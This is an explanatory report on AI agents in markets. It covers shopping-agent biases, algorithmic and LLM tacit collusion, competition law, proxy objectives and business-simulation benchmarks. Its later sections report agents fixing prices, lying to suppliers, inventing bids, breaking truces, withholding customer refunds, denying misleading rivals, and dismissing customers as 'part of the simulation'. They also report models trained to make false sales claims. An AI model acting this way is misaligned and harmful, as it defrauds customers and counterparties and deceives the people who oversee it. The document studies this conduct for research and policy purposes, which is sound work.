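Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a few added more than 20 points. In *Toolflation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol buy software tools. The paper reports that seller agents spontaneously start tailoring their descriptions to AI buyers, and that this distorts the market.

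### The case for lower transaction costs

Even a shopping agent that makes mistakes may be worth using if it saves enough effort. *The Coasean Singularity?* bases its argument on transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine which activities firms do themselves and which they buy from others. Much of the work of using a market is reading and writing messages, which agents can do cheaply.

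Suppose sellers' prices for a service are spread evenly between $80 and $120. A buyer who collects *n* quotes can expect the lowest to be 80 + 40/(*n* + 1) dollars. Suppose also that each quote costs a person $5 in time and an agent 10 cents.

| Who searches | Best number of quotes | Expected price | Price plus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | $93.33 | $103.33 |
| Agent | 19 | $82.00 | $83.90 |

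The agent saves the buyer about $19. It also makes more purchases worthwhile, since someone who values the service at $95 would not bother to search without the agent.

Agents could also reduce profits that depend on buyers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage. They could make better matching mechanisms practical too. Deferred acceptance, for example, requires participants to rank their options. Few people would rank a thousand jobs, but an agent could do it from a description of what the person wants.

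These savings for one side can impose costs on the other. If each quote takes a seller $1.50 to prepare, the total cost of searching and quoting in the example rises from $13 to $30.40. Unless the extra quotes lead buyers to sellers with lower costs, welfare falls even though the buyer gains. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes a similar problem in hiring, where applicants flood employers with customised applications that take little effort to produce. One remedy is to charge whoever imposes the cost. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. If sellers charged $1.50 per quote, the buyer's agent would collect only four. If the sellers also used agents and could quote for 10 cents, searching and quoting would cost $3.80 in total for 19 quotes.

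The chapter also predicts that rational agents will resist advertising and nudges. Allouah and colleagues' results support this only in part. A "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, but the platform's own "Overall Pick" label made them much more likely to choose it, and a seller can still pay for a better position. Lower search costs may not make prices converge either. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to.

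### When misread preferences change prices

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm from agents that misread what people want. In the first, someone gets the wrong goods at the going price, like the owner of the two snowboards. In the second, the agents' mistakes distort prices, and everyone else then makes decisions based on those prices. A large market avoids the second harm if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

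Independence matters more than the number of buyers. Suppose each agent's estimate of what a product is worth to its deployer has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average error across *n* agents is then

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

With *σ* = $2 and 10,000 agents, the average error is typically about 2 cents if the agents' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it rises to about 89 cents, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. If supply is fixed and each buyer wants one unit less for every dollar added to the price, the market price moves by the full 89 cents. When the error is upward, buyers overpay and the higher price gives producers a false reason to expand.

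Agents' mistakes in what they buy must also average out, and they may not, even when errors in valuation do. Suppose a product costs $10, and 100 people value it at $12 while 900 value it at $8. Each person's agent is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate that value by $3. About half of the 100 don't get the product even though it is worth more to them than its price, and about half of the 900 get it even though it is worth less. Sales total about 500, compared with 100 if every agent had valued the product correctly.

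The shopping experiments suggest that agents' errors are correlated. All three models favoured the top row and the platform's recommended product, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that agents' responses to marketing cues were partly shared across models. Agents that run on the same model have even more errors in common. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and market shares shifted substantially between products. In a real market, such an update could change demand from all the model's users at once.

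Agents' mistakes can sometimes help buyers. Suppose a single seller with no costs charges $10 to customers who each value its product at $10. If their agents wrongly refuse to pay more than $6, the seller does best to cut its price to $6, and every customer gains $4. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work by Dai and Koh (2024) in which these lower prices can outweigh the harm from agents' mistakes. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger in practice, because Allouah and colleagues set the prices themselves and the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier sales.

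## Pricing agents that keep prices above the competitive level

Sellers' agents that learn from earlier sales can end up charging more than the competitive price, even if no deployer asked for this and the agents exchange no messages. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers keep the price up by reacting to one another. A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, because an agent may overcharge by mistake.

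### Why a seller might not undercut

In the earlier market, two sellers choose prices. Each seller's sales equal 4, minus its own profit per unit, plus two thirds of its rival's profit per unit. If both maximise their own profit, they charge 3 above cost and earn 9 each per period. If both charged 6 above cost, each would sell 2 units and earn 12, which would maximise their combined profit.

At that price, each seller can gain for one period by undercutting its rival. A seller that drops to 4 above cost while its rival stays at 6 sells 4 units and earns 16. But if the rival responds with a price war, in which both charge the competitive price of 3 above cost from the next period on, the seller that cut gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later period.

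The discount factor *δ* is what one unit of profit next period is worth today. Let *H* be a seller's profit at the high price, *U* its profit while undercutting and *C* its profit at the competitive price. Undercutting doesn't pay if

*H*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *U* + *δC*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ (*U* − *H*)/(*U* − *C*).

In the example, *δ* has to be at least (16 − 12)/(16 − 9), or about 0.57.

| Discount factor | Gain from undercutting | Value today of the later losses | Does undercutting pay? |
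|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12 | No |
| 0.95 | 4 | 57 | No |

The threat of a price war still deters undercutting if the sellers return to the high price after two periods, as long as the discount factor is above about 0.76.

Firms that change prices daily meet this condition easily, since an interest rate of 5% a year implies a daily discount factor of about 0.9999. It is harder for sellers to arrive at a high price without talking and to respond to cuts in a way that makes cutting unprofitable. Extra sellers also make the condition harder to meet. If *n* sellers of identical products split the profit equally, one that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for a period, so *δ* has to be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

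### Two agents that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning agents could solve this coordination problem by themselves. Their agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table estimating how much profit each action will eventually bring in each situation, or state. Here the state was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 states, and each agent's table held 3,375 estimates.

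After each period, an agent updates one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate in the new state).

Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the agent earns 0.3 and its highest estimate in the new state is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

In each period, the agent either picks the price with the highest estimate or explores by picking one at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price was 67% after 100,000 periods and fell to about 2% after a million.

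Customers chose between the two products and buying nothing. For 100 potential customers, seller 1's sales at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ were

100 × *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1).

Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller sells 47 units and earns 22.29. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 for each, sell 37 units of each and earn 33.75 per product. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion with the index

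*Δ* = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In the main experiment, the agents reached an index of about 85%, which corresponds to an average profit of 32 per seller. The index stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration. The index fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out what kept the price up, the researchers waited until the agents' strategies had settled, then forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period. The other agent cut its own price in the next period, in one example from the 1.78 both had been charging to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable for the agent that made it in more than 95% of cases.

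After a small forced price cut, both agents charged even less before raising their prices again. This makes sense as a punishment, but is hard to explain if the prices were just drifting back to their usual level.

### Punishment or too little exploration

Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin (2023) and Dou and colleagues (2024) suggesting a rival explanation, that learning agents may collude because they discard good strategies too early. Suppose an agent cuts its price early in training, just as its rival randomly picks a very low price. The cut earns little, so the agent lowers its estimate of what that price will earn. If exploration then fades, the agent may never try the cut again, even though it would now be profitable, and prices stay high without any threat of retaliation.

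The two explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | If punishment keeps prices high | If too little exploration does | Result in Calvano and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to undercut | It loses money | It may gain | It lost money in over 95% of cases |
| Calculate the best reply to the rival's final strategy | The agent already plays it, or nearly | A much better reply may exist | Average loss mostly below 0.5%, never above 1.2% |
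| Remove the agents' memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices may stay high | The index fell to a modest level |
| Increase exploration | Prices can stay high | Prices fall | Profits tended to be highest with a lot of exploration and slow learning |

These results favour punishment as the main explanation in this experiment. They don't rule out learning failures, because the agents rarely had an optimal response to every situation, and their profits depended somewhat on the starting values in their tables. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning sellers that chose quantities held back even more output without memory than with it. An agent with no memory can't punish a rival for its last move, so something other than punishment must have restricted output.

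If prices are high because the agents explored poorly, a competitor with a better agent can enter the market, undercut them and keep the profit. But if the agents keep prices high by punishing price cuts, the entrant will soon face a price war.

Both explanations concern agents that learn very slowly. With the middle settings for learning speed and exploration, strategies took about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Profits began to rise well before then, and a firm could train its agent in a simulation before using it. But what an agent learns with one rival doesn't transfer well to another. When the researchers paired trained agents with new partners, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

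### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. The researchers placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market in runs of 300 periods. Each agent could see its cost, both sellers' prices, its own recent sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program.

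Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt also instructed the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". Another encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor would typically sell more. The researchers ran each version 21 times. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Even without the reminder, agents with the first version correctly answered that lower prices sell more when asked.

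The table shows later tests alongside the second version. The index is the one that Calvano and colleagues used.

| Setting | Average price | Average profit per seller | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| The same, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
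| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

In theory, an agent that cares less about future profit should be more willing to undercut. But telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit barely changed its prices, and its notes mentioned price wars more often. A deployer therefore can't assume that an instruction will work like a change in the discount factor. GPT-5.2 also kept prices high in results from February 2026, so the behavior isn't limited to older models.

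To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, about 5% of a monopolist's profit margin per unit, but they show that the agents used the notes when setting prices.

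Evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by an average of only about 1 cent in the next period, or about 2 cents in the long run if the first cut was permanent. Given that reaction, an agent charging 1.79 could permanently lower its price to 1.69 and raise its profit from about 32.5 to 34.2 per period. The average may hide stronger reactions to larger cuts, but the average reaction alone would not deter undercutting. The agents' reluctance to start a price war may therefore do more to keep prices high than any war that would follow.

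In other experiments, Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different prompts. Prices still stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the more competitive prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the products differed in quality.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical, patient agents kept prices high, while differences between agents generally weakened collusion. However, a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model held a high price and the smaller one followed. Instructing the agents not to collude pushed prices below the competitive level, to only a few cents above cost, so a deployer that used this instruction would earn almost nothing.

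Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. They divided the market between them, which reduces competition for each product. In Fish and colleagues' repeated first-price auctions, two agents valued the item equally, so competition should have left them almost no profit. They earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed the benefit of low bids, and 0.6% when it stressed winning.

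None of these pricing agents could send messages. Fish and colleagues note that language models did use messages to collude in an Andon Labs experiment that simulated a vending business.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms seldom disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. About 30% of stations changed on several measures within four weeks, most of them in mid-2017, and the researchers classified these stations as adopters.

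A station might buy software because it expects its margin (retail price minus wholesale price) to rise anyway, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used decisions by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption, because those decisions are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In an early version of the study, they reported that in markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did.

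This pattern fits the theory of price wars. If only one station can respond quickly, the other can still undercut it or decline to match its price increases. Once both respond quickly, a station that cuts its price gains little before its rival matches the cut.

The study is better evidence that software reduced competition than of how it did so. It doesn't show that the software learned to punish price cuts, because a fixed rule of matching a rival's price within minutes would also discourage them. The researchers also inferred from pricing behaviour which stations had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified some.

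### Why competition law looks for an agreement

US federal law bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers that independently watch and match each other's prices don't break this law, even if they all charge the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues attribute this lenient approach partly to a belief that people find it extremely hard to collude without talking. Courts would also struggle to design a remedy, since they can't realistically order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices.

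Two firms that independently deploy Q-learning agents have made no agreement, so there is no evidence of one. Their managers may not even know what strategy the agents have learned. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a speech can't remove the need to prove an agreement.

The best-known US case concerns RealPage's rent-setting software and involves a more traditional kind of evidence. Renters alleged that landlords conspired to raise rents and exchanged sensitive information through the software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

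In May 2026, a federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The company must stop using landlords' confidential data to help set other landlords' rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. It did not have to admit wrongdoing. The settlement proposed in November 2025 still let RealPage train its models on such data if it was at least a year old.

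The renters' class actions settled for $359.9 million. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to a notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). A judge gave final approval in October, according to Monterose (2026), *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. Because these cases settled, they don't establish whether sharing an algorithm is itself illegal, and they are even less informative about agents that use only public prices. A legal expert quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, calls the outcome "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

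States have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, and bans coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two shops rent the same language model and let it read each other's prices, the model might meet the definition, but a plaintiff would still need to show an agreement or coercion.

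New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to residential rents. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that gathers and processes data from several landlords and recommends rents or lease terms. This removes much of the difficulty of proving that landlords agreed with each other. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law on free-speech grounds.

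The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as being under the firm's control, much like an employee. A firm can't escape liability for an illegal practice by blaming its software, and competitors that pass sensitive information through a shared tool may be breaking the law. But EU law also lets firms adapt independently to what they see their competitors do, which is nearly all that Calvano and colleagues' agents did.

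Hadfield and Koh describe a case that falls between these rules, which they call "backdoor collusion". A developer could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. Each firm would pay more for such an agent if its competitors used one too, even if the firms never spoke to each other. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting software on the understanding that competitors will use it to stabilise prices. The law firm also advised against publicly disclosing information about pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could interpret disclosure as communication or tacit collusion with competitors. A seller that published its agent's code to win cooperation, as in the open-source games described earlier, would run this risk.

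### Testing agents and changing the market

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. Such a test would also need the competitors' agents, with everything they had learned. Otherwise a colluding agent might look competitive, just as the trained agents did when they were first paired with new partners.

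A forced price cut gives better evidence of collusion than the code or prompt, because it shows whether competitors respond and whether undercutting is profitable. Neither the Q-learning rule nor GPT-4's instructions mentioned collusion. Asking the agent doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, its answer was no.

Limits on shared data address what renters alleged in the RealPage case. Those limits would not have stopped the agents in these experiments from keeping prices high, because the agents saw only posted prices and their own results. Hiding posted prices from competitors would make it harder to punish a price cut, but it would also hide them from shoppers who want to compare.

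A marketplace could instead make undercutting more rewarding. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied how platform design can protect buyers from Q-learning sellers. Suppose the platform in the two-seller example showed the cheaper product first, so that undercutting earned 24 instead of 16. The discount factor needed to sustain the high price would rise from 0.57 to (24 − 12)/(24 − 9), or 0.8. Patient agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could still sustain it.

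The platform could go further and let the seller that cut first keep the top position during the price war. If that seller still earned at least 12 per period, it would lose nothing by giving up the high price, so the high price would be unstable however patient the sellers were. But a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, so it might not choose this rule without pressure from a regulator or a competing platform.

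## Agents that pursue their assigned goal by unwanted means

Besides keeping prices high, an agent can make more money for its deployer by lying to a supplier or withholding a customer's refund. If its only instruction is to make money, both count as success. Profit is then a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the deployer wants but leaves part of it out.

### How a proxy first helps and then harms

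A shop owner cares about profit and about treating her customers well. She has ten units of resources, such as hours of staff time, and values the outcome at

√profit + √care,

where each term is the number of units spent on that purpose. The square roots mean that each further unit adds less than the one before. At first she spends four units on each purpose and leaves two idle, which gives her 2 + 2 = 4. She then hands the shop to an agent whose objective is to maximise profit.

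| Units for profit | Units for care | Idle units | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The agent's score rises with each row. The owner gains at first because the agent uses idle resources, but after that every unit it adds is taken from care. The best split, five units each, is worth 4.47 to her, so by the time the agent had used up the idle units, she had almost everything she could get. If she judged the agent by that early success, she would see no reason to change its objective.

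Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the agent's objective omits at least one. If the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could reduce an omitted attribute further, spend the freed resources on one that its objective includes, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled yet.

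Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster. Care can't fall below zero in the example, so the owner still keeps 3.16. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- However low a level of value someone names, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
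- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for the damage to outweigh any gain.

The first condition typically holds when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. The second condition would hold for the shop if the agent could keep taking on obligations to customers and leave the owner to meet them later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety of content and community well-being. Total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two of these four the proxy included.

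The theorems assume that every attribute uses up resources and that the agent optimises as far as it can. In a real shop, some care for customers pays for itself because satisfied customers come back. An agent that maximises profit over many years would therefore still take some care of them, while one with a deadline has less reason to.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2 is a benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, and Epoch AI describes the headline score as an average over five runs. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe,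 2026) reports that the agent is instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its final balance.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AI agents, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), an agent can report a rival to the management, but every report gets the same automated reply, and the management took no action in the July 2026 runs.

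Press accounts often mix up the two tests. TechRepublic, for example, reports Claude Opus 5's record of $11,182 as a result from the competition, but the model earned it running a machine without rivals. The table lists the two tests separately, with figures from TechFeed and from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance without rivals | Arena balance, July 2026 |
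|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | about $7,400 |
| Kimi K3 | | about $3,200 |

Claude Opus 4.6 set its record in February 2026. Claude World reports that in the Arena, the model organised a cartel that fixed prices at $2.50 and $3.00, and sold goods at markups of 22% to 75% to a rival that had run short of stock. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so, according to Futurism. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model avoided paying refunds.

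Its successor, Opus 4.7, also lied to suppliers and denied refunds, but in April it lost the Arena to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) bases this account on a post by Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' later tests, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, which supports the claim about its conduct.

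Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often, and that Andon Labs found no instance of the other deceptive or power-seeking conduct. In one run, the model agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

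Opus 4.8 made much less money than Opus 4.7, but honesty doesn't seem to have been the main reason. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine nearly empty, and it kept charging more than its rivals even after its sales had stopped. It also did better with less reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and lost details.

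Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, invented a competing offer to get a lower price from a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs, but it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if both models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

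### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

In the July runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It made up competing bids when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and dividing products between sellers.

A count of broken truces is hard to interpret. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a truce that Sol broke. All the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14.

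Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest product, so a one-cent price cut can win nearly every sale until other sellers respond. Sol's proposal would have harmed customers, while its betrayal saved them a little money. A deployer still has reason to worry about an agent that breaks its word, since other firms may stop dealing with it.

Unpaid refunds harm customers more directly. Over six Arena runs, Sol gave customers $655 back and finished first anyway, whereas Opus 5 gave back only $8.54. During one of those runs, Opus 5 concluded that it could leave customers' requests unanswered, because replying cost tokens as well as money and nobody seemed likely to punish it for staying silent. The difference between the two agents' refunds was only about $108 per run, or 1.5% of Sol's final balance, but an agent that maximises only its balance will withhold even small refunds if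 nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

The tests also don't show that cheating earns a model more money. GPT-5.5 won without cheating, and Fable 5 lost despite forming cartels. But these models also differ in skill, so comparing their balances can't isolate the effect of cheating. To measure that effect, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without the option to cheat.

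### Did the instruction or the simulation invite it?

Someone told to do "whatever it takes" in a board game could take it as permission to bluff and break alliances, and no one would call her dishonest. On this view, the agents were playing a game well, and the results are weak evidence of how they would treat real customers.

The instruction can't be the whole explanation, since models given the same goal behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel, and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected collusion in its reasoning because integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An employee given the same instruction would assume that fraud was forbidden, so it is worth testing whether an agent does too. But a harsh instruction tests only the worst case. To find out how much the instruction contributed, researchers could repeat the runs and tell the models to make money honestly.

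The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". This awareness may have made misconduct more common than it would be in a real shop, but it could also have made it less common, because a model that suspects a test may expect someone to check its behaviour. Opus 4.8 declined one price-fixing scheme as "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks its refusals came from fear of consequences rather than ethics.

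Awareness of the simulation does not explain everything Fable 5 did. In one run, it first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In a real business, an agent could also mistake an unusual situation for a simulation and treat real customers as if they did not matter.

Developers' own measurements seem to conflict with the Arena results, but they can both be correct. A few days before reports of the broken truces appeared, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Suppose a developer tests a model in 1,000 varied situations, of which ten involve fierce competition. A model that deceives in all ten, and in 1% of the others, has an overall rate of about 2%. A firm that wants an agent to negotiate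 with suppliers needs to know the rate for negotiations, which may be much higher than the overall rate.

Since every competitor gets the same goal, differences in conduct must come mostly from the models, and therefore from their training, though the comparison can't isolate which part of the training. Andon Labs blames training environments that reward bad behaviour. It also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it. It speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not how much harm the act does. This would make sense if training penalised only the misconduct that graders could spot, in which case the graders' approval was itself a proxy for good conduct. Alternatively, outright fraud may appear more often in training as an example of what to refuse.

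### An agent that gave its profit away

An agent can also be too generous to the other party in a trade. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 had run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, which helped with the experiment, restocked it. The agent's instructions were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

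Employees used the office chat system to talk the agent into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away. It offered a discount to Anthropic's employees even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts, then brought them back within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop lost money, and Futurism reports that a later shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did too.

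Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. In the shop owner's example, this is like moving resources from profit to care. With two units for profit and eight for care, the owner gets 4.24, less than the 4.45 she had when the agent used up the idle units.

Both this agent and Opus 5 were instructed to make money, but one gave customers discounts they had no claim to and the other withheld refunds they were owed. However, real employees testing the limits of an office shop are very different from simulated customers, and the two models differ in far more than how they respond to requests. Isolating the effect of training requires measuring the same model before and after it.

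### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played these people based on short biographies.

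The researchers then trained each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning kept the version that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and trained the model to produce more like it. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Neither method rewarded false claims as such. Before this training, one model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although nothing in the product description supported this.

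The table gives the results for text feedback. A win means the audience preferred the trained model's version to the original model's, so a 50% win rate would be no improvement. GPT-4o judged which texts were misleading or false.

| Task and model | Trained version wins | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
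| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, but the increases vary widely. Qwen's rate corresponds to a rise from 17 to 49 false posts out of 1,024 test posts, while the rise for Llama's sales pitches is only from about 23 to 27. The judge's results varied by more than that when it checked the untrained model's pitches three separate times, flagging between 1.76% and 2.54% of them. In the last row, training for engagement made the posts more accurate.

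El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language increased again. But the frequency of false campaign claims didn't change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour, which had increased with the first audience, became slightly less common. So what a model learns from competition depends on what its audience rewards.

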